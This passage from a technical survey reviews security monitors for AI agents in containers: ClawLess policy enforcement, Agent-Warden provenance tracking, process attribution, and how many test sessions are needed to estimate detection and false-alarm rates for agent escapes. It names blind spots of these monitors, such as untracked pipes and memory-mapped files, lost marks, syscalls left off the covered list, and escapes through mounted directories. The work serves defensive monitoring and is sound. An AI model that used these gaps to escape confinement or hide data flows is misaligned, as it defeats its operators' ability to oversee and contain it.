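*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed specifically for agents and assumes that every agent will eventually turn malicious because it reads so much unchecked text. This amounts to setting p close to 1, so nearly every alarm would be real, and false alarms would matter mainly because they interrupt the agent's work.

In a ClawLess policy, the operator states what the agent may do with each file, process, network socket and device. A solver checks the policy for contradictions, such as a downloaded script that has more permissions than the agent that runs it. ClawLess then translates the policy into rules about system calls. It enforces them with eBPF programs and a user-space kernel, a program that handles most of the container's system calls itself so that fewer reach the host's kernel.

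The policies can depend on what the agent did earlier. One rule forbids the agent to send anything over an outbound connection once it has read a sensitive file:

*Read(file, t) ⇒ □ ¬Write(socket)*

Here t is the time of the read and □ means "from then on". Without such a rule, the operator would have to forbid either the file or the connection from the start. But an agent usually reaches its language model over an outbound connection too, so under this rule it could be unable to continue after reading the file. Exempting the connection to the model would solve that problem, but the file's contents could then leave through that connection.

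Lu and colleagues give no detection rate, false-alarm rate or measure of slowdown. Their numbers are counts of published vulnerabilities. Docker had 37 in ten years, five of them rated above 9 on a ten-point severity scale, while containers with a user-space kernel had one. Docker is far more widely used and studied, so the counts overstate the difference in safety, but the general argument for a smaller attack surface is sound.

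The published description of the enforcement also has a gap. The eBPF program runs at a tracepoint, so it can't block a system call itself. The user-space kernel would have to block the call, or the process would have to be killed. The published list of system calls that the policies cover omits setns and unshare, so an operator who wanted the namespace signal would have to add them.

### Agent-Warden

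Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, built a provenance monitor that follows an agent's influence from process to process and file to file. The operator marks the agent's first process, and the monitor spreads the mark by four rules:

1. A new process inherits its parent's mark.
2. A file gets the mark when a marked process writes to it.
3. A process gets the mark when it reads a marked file.
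4. A parent process gets the mark when its marked child exits.

In the researchers' notation, τ lists which processes and files have a mark, and C records the connection that the latest event made. The new list is:

*τ ∨ (τ ⊗ C)*

The operation ⊗ passes marks along the connection, and ∨ ("or") keeps the existing ones. The paper uses "namespace" for changes to file names, so a "namespace edge" in its graphs means somebody renamed a file. These edges are unrelated to the kernel namespaces that separate containers.

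Cui and colleagues tested the Agent-Warden monitor by having an agent's script write a file and rename it. An unrelated script on the host later started a program that read the file. The agent's activity log ended before that read, but Agent-Warden still linked the read to the agent. The researchers repeated the scenario 30 times with each of two versions of the monitor on each of two machines, and the monitor produced the expected chain of events in all 120 runs. This shows that the method is repeatable, but not how often the monitor would miss other scenarios, since every run used the same one.

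The monitor slows the system little enough that it can be left running. In a separate workload that created processes and handled files 1,000 times in a row, it increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5% and processor time spent in the kernel by 0.6% to 3.7%.

This kind of tracking could help with escapes in which a host program acts for the container, since the graph would show the host program reading something the agent wrote. But treating every mark as an alarm would cause many false alarms. Suppose a backup program on the host reads the agent's log file. The program and the backup files it writes get the mark, and when the program exits, its parent gets it too. If the parent is the host's service manager, every service it starts afterwards inherits the mark, and soon much of the machine appears to be under the agent's influence.

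Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth rule can create connections where no data moved. They chose it to avoid losing track of short-lived helper processes, which agents start constantly. A monitor could keep the marks for investigation and raise an alarm only for particular combinations, such as when a marked host program writes to the host's system files.

The monitor can also lose marks. It stores a file's mark with the kernel's in-memory copy of the file's metadata, so the mark disappears if the kernel discards that copy or the machine restarts. It doesn't track data through pipes, shared memory, network connections or memory-mapped files. An agent can use any of these during ordinary work, so data may have moved through them even if the graph doesn't show it.

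### Keeping track of an agent's processes

Any detection rate also depends on whether the monitor knows which processes belong to the agent. Pirch and colleagues ran into this problem when they used eBPF programs to check whether their attacks had succeeded. They first attached the monitor to the agent's process, but that could miss the actions of its child processes. Containers that the agent launched caused a second problem. Docker's service on the host starts their processes at the agent's request, so those processes aren't the agent's children.

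The researchers solved this by tracking every system call that creates a process and every Docker command on the machine. They report that the monitor then covered all combinations of agents, subagents and containers in their tests. But each agent ran in its own virtual machine, so the researchers could assume that any Docker command came from the agent under test. On a host with 200 agents, the monitor would also have to identify which agent sent each command.

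King and colleagues used a simpler method, running a separate copy of strace inside each container. In a trial of 30 sessions, run three at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events went to the wrong session's log. But strace follows only the descendants of the process it was attached to, so it would miss a container that the agent launched through an outside service. It would also miss any process that was already running when logging started.

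Mistakes of this kind affect both terms of the formula. If the monitor loses track of a process, it may miss the escape, which lowers D. If it attributes Docker's own work to the agent, it raises false alarms, which increases F. Labeling processes by cgroup is enough to track ordinary child processes. For containers launched through Docker, the operator needs to either log who made each request or deny agents access to the Docker service.

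### How many sessions a test needs

An operator can measure F by running the monitor in a mode that records alarms without acting on them. The number of sessions has to be large. If a monitor raises no false alarm in n harmless sessions, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level:

| Harmless sessions without a false alarm | Highest plausible F |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
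| 1,225, the number of attack-free sessions in the study by King and colleagues | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

At 10,000 sessions a day, a monitor that raised no false alarms would reach the last row in three days. The sessions should cover the full range of tasks, because 30,000 repetitions of one task provide little evidence about the others. Somebody also has to investigate every alarm during the trial, or a real escape could end up on the whitelist.

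The detection rate, D, is harder to measure because few operators will see enough real escapes. They can instead stage escapes on disposable machines by several methods, including through wrongly mounted directories, which cause no namespace change. By the same rule, detecting all of 300 staged escapes would support a detection rate of about 99%, but only for escapes like those tested.
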